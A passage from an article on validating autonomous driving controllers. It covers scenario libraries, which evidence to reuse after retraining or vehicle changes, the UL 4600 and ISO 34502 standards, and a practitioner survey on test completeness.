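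Every known failure should go into a library of test scenarios that each new version has to drive. Passing shows that the old problems are gone, but it doesn't measure the new version's failure rate. If the developers also use the library for training, it becomes an even weaker test, because the controller may have learned those scenarios.

| Change | Evidence that remains useful | What to repeat |
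|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller | checks of the simulator, measurements of the vehicle, the scenario library | failure rate, margins, trend and the search for rare failures |
| Same controller in a different vehicle | traffic models, tests of unchanged software on the same computer | brake and steering measurements, track laps, and all simulated results that depend on how the vehicle moves |
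| New computer or decision interval | traffic models, measurements of the vehicle | delay, long software runs and the failure rate |
| New version of the simulator | track and road results | a sample of passed and failed runs, then the full test if the results differ |
| New roads or weather | results for the old conditions | tests in the new conditions, then the overall rate |

Engineers can use the conservative Bayesian method to apply some evidence about an old controller to a new one, if they can justify believing that the new version is at least as safe. After retraining a neural network, they need separate evidence for that belief.

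The Tartu study gives a good reason to be cautious about changing vehicles. Sisask and colleagues' controllers made no meaningful progress in CARLA when trained without variation in steering and acceleration response, because they steered too much or too little for CARLA's cars. Gigaflow's network takes the vehicle's size and responsiveness as inputs, which should make it easier to transfer to other vehicles. A tester would still have to show that a particular vehicle is within the range the network was trained on.

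### Standards and industry practice

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard doesn't set a test distance. Developers choose the target and the amount of testing, and must justify both. A long-run result could support one claim in the safety case, for example that collisions with a lead vehicle are rare on dry motorways. Developers would need other evidence that the simulator is accurate enough for that claim.

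ISO 34502, published in 2022, describes how to evaluate automated driving on motorways and similar roads by testing it in scenarios. It concentrates on dangers that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, which is similar to separating avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. The UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring of vehicles in service. Monitoring is especially useful for finding rare failures, because a large fleet soon drives further than any track test.

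Companies therefore have to decide for themselves when they have tested enough. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with practitioners at one car company to find out which problems in testing automated driving mattered most to them. The practitioners proposed 12 questions, and five people rated them from 1 to 5. Two questions tied for the highest average rating, 4.4. Both were about end-to-end systems, in which a learned model handles the whole task from sensors to driving plan. One was how to argue that testing such a system is complete, and the other was how the end-to-end design should change their testing.

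The credibility of simulation scored 4.2, and reusing safety evidence across new versions and software updates scored 3.8. With only five raters, an average shifts by 0.2 if one person changes one answer by a point, so the exact order means little.

The researchers then searched for studies on the two top questions and found 1,389 papers, of which 17 were relevant. Sixteen of these describe ways to generate dangerous scenarios, which help testers find failures. Only one deals with completeness, although the practitioners also wanted to know when they could stop looking for failures.

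A group of 21 practitioners discussed the 17 papers. They liked scenarios at the limit of what a vehicle can manage, because differences between versions are clearest there. They also saw a use for a method that searches for situations where a new version drives worse than the old one. They already used techniques similar to subset simulation, but said these work poorly when a scenario has many variables.

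They were less convinced by methods that chain several complex programs together or produce unrealistic traffic. They found some methods' scenarios hard to interpret, including those from Haq and colleagues' learned tester, which later did no better than random testing when Giamattei and colleagues repeated the study. They also could not yet run some of the proposed searches on a large scale, because many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers cannot freely change.

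The method in the one paper on completeness uses real examples of a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, to learn which speeds and distances tend to occur together, then generates plausible variations. The practitioners considered this highly relevant to their work. But Song and colleagues list four unsolved problems: how to set a coverage target, how much coverage is achievable, how to measure coverage, and how it relates to safety.
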